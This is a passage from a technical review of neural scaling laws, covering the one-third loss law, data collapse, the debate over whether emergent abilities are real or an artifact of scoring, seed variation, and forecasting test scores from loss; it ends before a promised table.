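They tested this with a small network that had to compress and then recover 10,240 features. When the network represented nearly all of them with overlaps (superposition), the loss fell approximately as 1/m, whether the feature frequencies declined exponentially, as a power law or linearly. When it represented only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. For frequencies proportional to 1/i^α, where i is the rank of a feature, the exponent was then about α − 1. This case resembles the quantization model, in which a network learns skills in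 order of frequency. Inheritance should therefore fail when features are in superposition, which researchers can check by examining how a model represents its tokens.

Even with strong superposition, the exponent again depends on the data if feature frequencies fall steeply enough. Poorly represented rare features then dominate the loss, and the expected exponent is 2(α − 1), which is greater than 1 when α exceeds 1.5.

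The account of depth comes from a companion paper that Liu and Gore summarize. If each layer performed one small step of a smooth calculation, the loss would fall with depth ℓ as 1/ℓ³. If the layers instead did similar jobs with independent errors, the errors would partly cancel and the loss would fall as 1/ℓ, because the average of ℓ independent estimates has a squared error proportional to 1/ℓ. Measurements on language models favor the second possibility. The theory allowed both exponents, and the exponent was selected using the measurements, so the agreement with 1/ℓ is weaker support than if the theory had predicted it in advance.

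Liu and Gore add the three effects together:

L = L₀ + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_τ/τ^(1/3)

Here L₀ is the irreducible loss, τ is dynamic time, and the three c's are coefficients. A large transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For a given N, loss is lowest when depth is proportional to width, so N grows as m³ and the two size terms together fall as N^(−1/3). If τ is proportional to D, the exponents for model size and data are both 1/3, close to the refitted DeepMind values of 0.348 and 0.366. The best model size grows as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss at that size falls as C^(−1/6).

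Liu and Gore propose that current language models form a universality class, meaning that changing the data or the details of the architecture changes the coefficients but not the exponents. They conclude that researchers should study the coefficients, which determine the best shape of a network and the best number of training tokens per parameter.

### Testing the claim of universality

The proposal meets some of the requirements that physicists place on such a claim. It gives conditions for membership that researchers can check without knowing a model's scaling exponent. A model belongs if it uses softmax functions, learns from text in which the next token is usually fairly predictable, represents far more features than its width, and has layers that do similar jobs. Researchers can check the first two conditions before measuring any loss curve, but they must examine a trained model to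 check the last two.

The claim also covers more than one exponent, but only those for width, depth and time can be tested independently, because the exponents for N, D and C follow from them by arithmetic. The table gives the values from fits in which the exponents were free to vary. One row comes from Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, and the others from Liu and Gore. Farseer is a series of language models whose width and depth grow in exact proportion.

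| Models | Width (predicted: 1) | Depth (predicted: 1) | Model size (predicted: 1/3) | Data or time (predicted: 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, about 200 runs with the lowest loss | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | Not fitted | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| DeepMind, 235 runs | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | Not fitted | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | Not fitted | Not fitted | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
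| Pythia, four models | Not fitted | Not fitted | Not fitted | 0.31 to 0.37 |

All the values are near the predictions, which is a real success for the theory because they could have been far off. But the differences are larger than the error bars allow. An exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01 is more than three standard errors from 1/3. The first two rows use the same collection of runs, yet leaving out different ones moved the exponent for data by four standard errors, so the choice of runs matters more than the quoted uncertainty suggests. Liu and Gore expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, which gives them a reason to discard some runs, but the theory does not specify in advance which ones.

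Most of Liu and Gore's graphs show fits with the exponents fixed at the predicted values, which are less informative than fits that estimate the exponents. In the DeepMind data, a fit with an exponent of 1/6 accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the variation in loss at the best model size. However, that fit has only seven points and two adjustable constants, and Liu and Gore located the best sizes with a formula that already contained exponents of 1/3. For Pythia, they estimate three constants, for width, depth and irreducible loss, from only six models, and they accept that this evidence is less conclusive than the evidence for time.

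Barkeshli and colleagues independently tested the effect of width by training two-layer transformers with widths from 64 to 2,048 on English text. Embeddings made up most of the parameters in the narrower networks, so the total number of parameters, N, grew only slightly faster than the width, m. A loss that fell as 1/m should therefore have an exponent of about 0.8 in terms of N. The measured exponent averaged 0.35, and it was 0.50 in similar experiments with a different rule for setting initial weights and learning rates. These networks may be too small or too briefly trained for the formula to apply. But if the geometry of the representation fixes the exponent, changing the rule for initial weights and learning rates should not alter it, so the comparison should be repeated with larger models.

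The coefficients are uncertain too. The best number of training tokens per parameter is the cube of the ratio between two fitted coefficients, and cubing magnifies any error. Liu and Gore obtain about 60 for Pythia, 36 for the DeepMind models and 21 for Farseer. When they fit the DeepMind runs by total size instead of by width and depth, they get about 24. Even if the exponents are right, a developer couldn't tell from these fits whether to use 24 or 36 tokens per parameter.

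Coppola, Helias and Ringel have applied the renormalization group to neural networks that are only slightly nonlinear. They sort changes to the networks into relevant and irrelevant ones, as physicists do for magnets. Liu and Gore infer from similar exponents that the details of an architecture don't matter, but their proposal lacks a calculation of this kind, which would show why. However, Coppola and colleagues assume that the data follow a power law, so their work does not support the claim that exponents do not depend on the data.

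### Why a data collapse does not identify the cause

A data collapse can look like strong evidence for universality. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found a very precise collapse in the training curves of transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters. They trained the models on small images and on records of chess games, giving each size its compute-optimal amount of training. They subtracted the irreducible loss from each curve, then divided both the loss and the compute by their final values, and the curves for different sizes nearly coincided. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the differences between sizes over much of training were smaller than the random differences between repeated runs of one model.

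Qiu and colleagues also explain why this happens, at least for a constant learning rate. Suppose the reducible loss is t^(−μ) + N^(−ν), where t is the number of training tokens so far, N is the model size, and the units are chosen to remove the coefficients. At the best split of compute, μ·t^(−μ) equals ν·N^(−ν). The two terms therefore keep the same ratio, ν/μ, at the end of training for every model size. Let x be the fraction of training completed and r = ν/μ. Dividing the loss at x by the final loss gives

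(r·x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

N cancels out, so models of all sizes follow the same curve. For example, if both exponents are 1/3, every model's reducible loss one-eighth of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value.

The cancellation works for any positive values of μ and ν, so exponents inherited from word frequencies would produce a collapse, as would exponents fixed by a softmax. Qiu and colleagues prove that this rescaling works only if the lowest loss at each level of compute follows a power law. That condition is not sufficient, but it is sufficient for the loss to be a sum of two power laws and for each model to be trained for the best length of time. A collapse is therefore evidence about the form of the loss and the quality of the training setup, not about the source of the exponents. The shape of the shared curve depends on μ, but also on how the learning rate changes during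 training.

Engineers can use a collapse without knowing its cause, because comparing whole curves can reveal a poor training plan before the final losses do. In the chess experiments, Qiu and colleagues made the training data grow as N^1.2 instead of the estimated best N^1.02. The final losses became only slightly worse, but the curves visibly separated.

Liu and colleagues subtracted a separately fitted constant from each Pythia model's loss and found that the remainders lay on one line when plotted against dynamic time. This suggests that the training part of the loss has about the same coefficient for every model size. The result fits the one-third law, but other laws that depend only on dynamic time could also produce it.

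### One-third against 0.14 to 0.19

The data-based theory of Cagnetta and colleagues and the one-third law make different predictions about the same kind of training.

| | Inherited from the text | Produced by the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for data | 0.14 to 0.19 in two collections | 1/3 |
| Effect of changing the text | A different exponent | A different coefficient |
| Effect of more passes through the same text | Little gain once the model has learned its statistics | Further gains, if the text is varied enough |
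| Where the power law ends | When the model uses its whole context | When its outputs are nearly as sharp as the text requires |

The third row matters for forecasts. If the amount of text sets the limit, progress will slow when developers run out of text. Liu and Gore argue instead that the number of training steps sets the limit, so developers could keep lowering the loss by reusing good text.

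Part of the disagreement over the exponents may be an artifact, because Cagnetta and colleagues' values come from fits that leave out the irreducible loss. If 56 percent of the loss were reducible, such a fit would give 0.185 for a true exponent of 1/3. We can't tell how much the theories differ until someone repeats the analysis with the irreducible loss included.

Liu and Gore suggest that each theory is right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model's outputs are fairly flat, the softmax is almost linear, and the data determine the exponent. Later the outputs become peaked, and the loss follows the one-third law. But when two falling power laws are added, the steeper one matters most at first and the shallower one dominates in the end, whereas a change from 0.14 or 0.19 to 1/3 goes from shallower to steeper. For that to happen, the slower, data-limited part of the loss would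 have to stop mattering, and the proposal does not explain why it would.

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory offers another way to combine the two. In it, the loss curve's exponent is the smaller of the data-based exponent and δ, which depends on the network. If the softmax sets δ at 1/3, the data should still determine the exponent for text like theirs, including late in training.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by training the same transformer on two artificial languages, with one pass through the data for each. The languages would have a known irreducible loss and equally peaked next-token probabilities, but their correlations would give data-based exponents of 0.15 and 0.6. If the data alone determine the exponent, the loss exponents should be 0.15 and 0.6. If the softmax alone does, both should be 1/3. If the slower process always limits how fast the loss falls, they should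 be 0.15 and 1/3. Repeating the runs with several passes through a smaller body of text would show whether the limit comes from the amount of text or the number of steps.

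## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The loss of a language model is an average over all kinds of text, and it falls smoothly with scale. But scores on a particular test sometimes stay at the level of guessing across several model sizes and then climb steeply. Researchers call an ability that appears this way emergent. If such jumps are real, a developer could test a series of models for a dangerous ability, find nothing, and then train a somewhat larger model that has it.

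Researchers saw abilities appear suddenly before the phenomenon had a name. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* reports that the first GPT model, in 2018, abruptly got better during training at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, although it wasn't trained for that task.

### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. They traced the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. They looked for scores that were close to random up to some scale and well above random beyond it, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities.

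The best-known figure in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" has eight plots of test scores against training compute on a logarithmic axis. In one, GPT-3 models score close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reach 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reach 68 billion. In another, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer do no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while models with 70 to 280 billion do much better.

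Few models lie behind most of these curves.

| Model family | Number of sizes | Last step in parameters | Last step in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 13 | 69 to 137 billion | 5 times |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 13 to 175 billion | 14 times |
| Gopher | 4 | 7.1 to 280 billion | 43 times |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 7.1 to 70 billion | 66 times |
| PaLM | 3 | 62 to 540 billion | 9 times |

For Gopher and Chinchilla, the whole rise on MMLU happens between the last two points. The plot would look the same whether the score jumped at one size or climbed steadily over the 43-fold or 66-fold increase in compute between those points.

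A flat curve is also poor evidence of a permanent limit. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the reason. PaLM, which has the same basic design, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. The threshold for a given task can also differ between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, with more than twice as many, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain the difference.

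### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If the test gives credit only for an exact match, the expected score is p^10.

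| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from the first row to the second removes three errors per answer but adds only 11 percentage points to the score, while going from the third to the fourth removes less than one error and adds 55 points. A short test makes the improvement look even more sudden. On 100 questions, the model in the first row has a 91 percent chance of getting none right, so it would seem to have no ability.

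Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores jumped, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts for an answer of L tokens. These predictions could have failed, but four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the two largest, are too few to establish either a smooth curve or a jump.

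They also surveyed BIG-Bench. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and two of them, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases that a human annotator had labeled emergent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use these two metrics, since widely used metrics would account for most of the cases anyway. They compared metrics directly for LaMDA, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

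The automatic screen in this survey divides the full range of a model family's scores by the typical change from one size to the next. Scores of 25, 26, 25 and 60 percent give a result of 35, while a steady climb from 25 to 60 percent in three equal steps gives 3. If the two small changes were two points instead of one, the first result would fall by half, so the screen is sensitive to noise among models that are guessing. Chance can also produce some jumps, because about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make about 88,000 combinations.

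Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. As they enlarged a network that compresses and reconstructs small photographs, its average error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. As networks that classify handwritten characters grew, their accuracy improved gradually on single images but suddenly when they had to get several in a row right. These results prove that a metric can be enough to produce a jump, but not that the metric produced the jumps in language models.

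The formula also limits how steep such a jump can be. If the loss per token on a task falls toward zero as a power law, raising exact match from 10 to 90 percent requires the loss to fall by a factor of ln(0.1)/ln(0.9), or about 22. A longer answer moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis but does not make it steeper. With an exponent of 0.35, close to the refitted DeepMind value for model size, this rise would require about 7,000 times as many parameters, which is five times the ratio between the largest and smallest GPT-3 models. The step from 13 to 175 billion parameters would lift a score of 1 percent only to about 16 percent. A larger jump means that the model's accuracy per token on that task is improving faster than its general loss, which the scoring rule does not explain.

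### What the metric argument leaves open

Some tasks require every step to be right. One wrong line can stop a program from running, and one false step makes a proof invalid. Windows on Theory compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. Jump height increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are correct, and anyone who cares whether the athlete clears the hurdle needs the second one.

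Finding a smooth metric after an ability has appeared is also different from predicting the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their metrics for tasks that large models could already do, and they knew which tokens made up a correct answer. Researchers may not know how to divide a task that no model can do yet into parts whose success they can measure. They would also need to know how high the smooth metric must rise before a model can do the whole task.

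A metric can improve smoothly for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. In three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answer fell while accuracy was still at chance. But the loss on the wrong answers fell too, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only around the scale at which accuracy rose, so the earlier fall did not show that the models were learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

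Other continuous metrics have not removed the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on the MMLU and C-Eval exams, accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a threshold. Wei and colleagues also saw jumps under metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with simulations in which two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, were sharply nonlinear. That reply does not apply to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used as a smooth metric.

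They did not claim to have ruled out emergence, and wrote that only some of the abilities reported earlier appeared to be mirages. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to the public in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not support that claim, because they rescored existing models and did not predict the abilities of a new one.

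### Models that differ only in their random seed

Most of the plots in this debate show one trained model per size. Training also depends on chance, because a number called the random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models that differed only in their seeds. On some tasks the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not, with few in between.

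In the main experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some models mastered the longer sums and others mostly failed. In a similar counting task, performance jumped suddenly as the models grew with one seed, but followed a nearly straight line with another.

The choice of summary statistic can change the plot. Suppose, for example, that successful models score 95 percent, failed ones score 5 percent, and the share of successes rises steadily with model size.

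| Model size | Share of seeds that succeed | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 23% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% | 41% |
| 3 | 60% | 95% | 59% |
| 4 | 80% | 95% | 77% |

The average score rises steadily, although no model scores near 41 or 59 percent. The most common score jumps between sizes 2 and 3, although nothing special happens there. A researcher who trained one model per size would see a single clean jump 54 percent of the time, and that jump could occur at any of three places. In 39 percent of cases, the researcher would see a larger model fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

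The addition experiment followed a similar pattern. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average, the share of models above 20 percent accuracy and the average score of those models mostly rose gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful models first appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. In the counting task, no one-layer model of any width could handle sequences longer than those it had trained on, though all were nearly perfect at the training lengths. So there was a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

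The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes continuously, so exact-match scoring did not produce the groups.

Training hundreds of larger language models from scratch would have cost too much. The researchers instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, erased part of the last layers and retrained each model with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the mixture, the smaller models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25 percent or above. The larger models all scored around 25 percent or higher. The loss on MMLU also fell into separate groups, but the general training loss did not. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the split was mainly between models that had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and models that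 had not. This is evidence of a sudden gain in following the format, rather than in knowledge of subjects such as history or law.

Variation between seeds can also make a larger model look worse. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks got wider, because fewer seeds succeeded at the intermediate widths. The successful models kept improving with width.

### Attention patterns behind a sudden gain

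The split between seeds does not show what the successful models have learned. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size and checkpoints saved throughout training. In one task, the model read the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. Other tasks included continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

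The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 training steps apart. The timing varied by seed. On the copying task, some small models had not learned to continue the sequence by the end of training, but all ten seeds had learned to at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned earlier on average. This links jumps during training to jumps with scale. If every model trains for the same number of steps, those that would have learned the task later appear to lack the ability.

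To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do a task with the one just before it. An attention head's attention pattern is the set of weights it gives to earlier tokens.

1. They gave both checkpoints the same text and recorded the attention patterns of the later one.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint again, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded pattern, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. They repeated this for every head.
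3. They chose the 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced all of their patterns at once, leaving the earlier model's weights unchanged.

This restored most of the missing ability, so the rest of the earlier model could evidently do its part already and lacked only the right attention patterns. In the copying task, two of the important heads had changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to following clear patterns. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy, and neither head was enough on its own.

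The experiment changes the supposed cause directly, so it gives stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and accuracy would. However, the heads were chosen for their effect on the same text used to measure the result, so some improvement was to be expected. Plotting probability can also hide early progress, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 greatly reduces the loss but would be hard to see on an axis from 0 to 1.

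Their artificial tasks avoid both problems. In one, each output bit depended on whether the sum of 3 particular bits of a 16-bit input was odd or even, so they knew in advance which positions the model should attend to. The loss itself stayed flat and then fell abruptly each time the model found the inputs for another output bit. When they nudged the attention toward the right positions from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. In a second task, models reading rows of 512 cells made no progress in 10,000 steps without this help, but learned immediately with it. At least in these tasks, the delay therefore came from having to find a few relevant positions among many. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for models above a billion parameters and for more sophisticated abilities.

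### How sudden gains add up to a smooth average

Loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns each skill abruptly. Suppose a test depends equally on 1,000 skills and a model acquires each one all at once, at a different time. Each gain changes the average by a thousandth of the total, which is too little to see. The slope of the average shows how many skills the model is acquiring per training step, but not which ones. A thousand skills that all improved slowly could produce the same curve, so a smooth average is not evidence that the individual abilities are improving smoothly.

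Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, 2026) measured the effect with 64 small tasks that appeared in the training data at different frequencies. The loss on each task dropped sharply, generally earlier for the more common tasks. The drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for the median task.

Real text is more complicated, because predicting one token can take several skills. In another experiment by Minniti and colleagues, the answer to each task depended on two hidden bits. The first bit alone determined the answer half of the time and otherwise left two equally likely answers. The loss therefore fell to half a bit, paused, and dropped to zero when the model learned to compute the second bit. With many skills, such steps merge into a smooth decline. Michaud and colleagues, who proposed the quantization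 model, examined individual tokens across the Pythia models and found a few whose loss fell at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. That fits a mixture of sudden gains, but gradual learning would look similar.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a way to separate the skills without naming them in advance. The method divides the change in each token's loss by the direction in which the model's weights moved, then groups tokens whose losses changed at the same time along the same direction. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the ordinary loss curves revealed only the positions of the digits, while grouping the divided curves also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. The method also found hidden breakthroughs in a model trained on English.

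Averaging over questions has the same effect as averaging over skills. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model could master different examples of one task at different times, even though it reused many of the same attention heads. The score on a benchmark with hundreds of questions can therefore rise gradually even when the model suddenly learns to answer each one.

### Separating artifacts from mechanisms

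The flat start of an emergence plot is often an artifact of strict scoring and short tests. The steepness of the rise is unreliable when the model sizes are far apart, and so is its position when each size has only one seed. A smooth curve can also be an artifact if it averages over seeds, questions or skills that each change abruptly.

A jump is better evidence of a learned mechanism if it appears in the loss on individual answers, recurs across random seeds, and comes earlier when a researcher supplies the missing part of the mechanism. The jump in the ability to copy a sequence comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The exams in the 2022 plots combine many skills, so a jump in their scores could have several causes at once.

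A jump in ability is no easier to predict when a real mechanism causes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, warns that tests of smaller models or earlier checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. Zhao and colleagues recommend separately predicting the chance that a training run acquires the ability and how well a successful run performs. Small models can help predict that chance. If 5 percent of seeds succeed at some small size, a single run will miss the ability 95 percent of the time, but 50 runs have a 92 percent chance of finding it at least once. Below the minimum capacity for the task, however, every seed fails, so more runs don't help predict the ability.

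## Predicting test scores from training loss

Developers can often forecast a large model's loss from much smaller training runs, but they also want to know what the model will be able to do. A common approach is to predict the loss from the compute and then the test score from the loss, but the second step is much less reliable.

### From compute to loss to score

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis et al., 2024) tested this two-stage method on models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

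1. Fit the loss of the small models with L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η), where C is compute and M is the number of training tokens per parameter. This is the DeepMind formula with equal exponents for size and data, rewritten so that M affects only the coefficient.
2. Give the models a set of tests, and fit their average share of wrong answers with ε − k·e^(−γL), where ε, k and γ are constants.
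3. Predict the large model's loss with the first formula and put it into the second.

The loss cannot fall below E, so the formulas imply that the share of wrong answers cannot fall below ε − k·e^(−γE). A mistake in estimating E therefore affects forecasts for very large models, even if the formulas fit the small models well.

Gadre and colleagues forecast the results of 6.9-billion-parameter models using about a twentieth of the compute needed to train one. The table gives the gap between the forecast and actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual rate. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a description.

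| Training text | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 82% | 2.9% |

The average is easier to predict, probably because irregularities in the separate tests partly cancel. It is useful for comparing models, but it does not show whether a model will be able to do a particular task. The best result was also partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest model out of the second fit, the gap rose from 0.05 to 10.6 percent. They had also chosen the 17 tests from a set of 46, keeping those on which a model with only 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. This excluded abilities that appear only in larger models.

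### Why equal loss often means equal score

Predicting test scores from training loss assumes that models with the same loss get the same score, however they reached that loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports a direct test. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them throughout training. On each of 12 tests, the scores of all three models followed the same curve when plotted against loss, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner.

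Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what has to stay fixed for such predictions to work. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training text substantially shifted the curve relating the two losses. Changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings had little or no effect on the curve, and even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, made little difference.

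They described the curve with

L_test = E_test + K·(L_general − E_general)^κ

where K and κ are constants. A curve of this form follows whenever both losses are power laws in compute. If the reducible losses on general text and on the test fall with exponents of 0.15 and 0.30, for example, then κ is 0.30/0.15, or 2. The shape therefore needs no mechanism of its own, but it is surprising that such different architectures share nearly the same curve. The quantization model suggests a possible reason. If the text determines the order in which models learn skills, the loss shows how far down the list a model has got.

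The relationship between loss and test scores can hold across some changes in how developers use the training text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 to 600 million parameters followed a single curve relating loss to score on each test, whether the researchers stretched a limited text by repeating or paraphrasing it.

But there are exceptions even when the text is the same, such as the split in MMLU scores among the models that Zhao and colleagues retrained with different random seeds. A model with a higher loss can also do better after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared billion-parameter models trained with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small. A model with strong weight decay had a higher loss than one with weak weight decay (2.71 versus 2.61) but did noticeably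 better after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also notes that training a model to follow instructions can change its scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute, so a curve measured before this stage may not apply to the model people eventually use.

We also can't tell from a shared curve what happens at losses that no model has reached. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens. On four tests, including MMLU and the math word problems of GSM8K, these models scored close to chance. The larger models began to improve on all four when their loss fell to about 2.2. Someone with only the 28 smaller models would have seen flat scores, with no sign of the loss at which they would start to rise.

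### How often individual tests are predictable

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had used. Scores on only 18 of them (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

Comparisons between training texts also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. When Lourie and colleagues compared models with equal loss on C4 text, the models trained on RedPajama did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, than those trained on C4. When they compared models with equal loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, so a C4 model has to become better at language in general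 to match a RedPajama model's loss on code. Both comparisons are valid, but models with equal loss on C4 text can have unequal loss on code.

The shape of a curve can also depend on the experiment. In Gadre and colleagues' data, scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction as the loss fell, but in a second study they followed a clean scaling law. The studies differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend did appear over the wider range in Gadre and colleagues' data.

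The 39 percent figure describes one set of models, none larger than 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the tests were too hard for them, so it is not a fixed property of tests. Lourie and colleagues say that scaling laws for such tests are unreliable under current practice, but that better measurement and estimation might overcome the problem.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

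Replacing the general loss with the loss on the correct answers may improve predictions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that predicts this loss first and then the score, using small models that take about 1 percent of the target model's compute. But even an accurate forecast of the correct answer's probability may not be enough to determine the score.

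On a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is usually the option it gives the highest probability. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question with four options, where the correct one has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has all of the remaining 0.6.

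In the invented example below, a steady improvement produces an irregular score. The two wrong options not shown have a probability of 0.02 each, and the remaining probability goes to words that are not among the options.

| Model | Probability of correct option | Loss on correct option | Probability of strongest wrong option | Correct option's share among the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
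| Small | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.08 | 45% | Right |
| Medium | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 41% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 68% | Right |

The probability of the correct option doubles at each step, so its loss falls by the same amount each time. But the medium model gets the question wrong because the probability of a wrong option has risen even more.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks. For each question in ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, they calculated the correlation between models' compute and their scores. About 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer, but only 40 percent did when it was the correct answer's share of the probability assigned to all the available options. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Using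 the Brier score did not restore them, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Averaging over many questions does not necessarily solve the problem, because the average probability of the wrong options does not show whether any one of them has a higher probability than the correct answer on a given question. Forecasters may therefore have to predict the probability of each option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together, which may make this possible. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

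### Forecasting an ability by fine-tuning

None of these methods helps much when every available model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model. With more examples, it appeared at a still higher loss, and they used this trend to forecast when stronger models would gain the ability.

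1. Fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on different numbers of examples, n, and test each one.
2. Describe the scores for each n as flat until the loss falls to a threshold L*, and rising in a straight line after that.
3. Fit the thresholds with L*(n) = c + k·(log n)^α, where c, k and α are constants.
4. Extend this curve down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The result is the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

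The curve was fitted to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table compares the training compute of the first model that had the ability with the least training compute from which the ability could be forecast.

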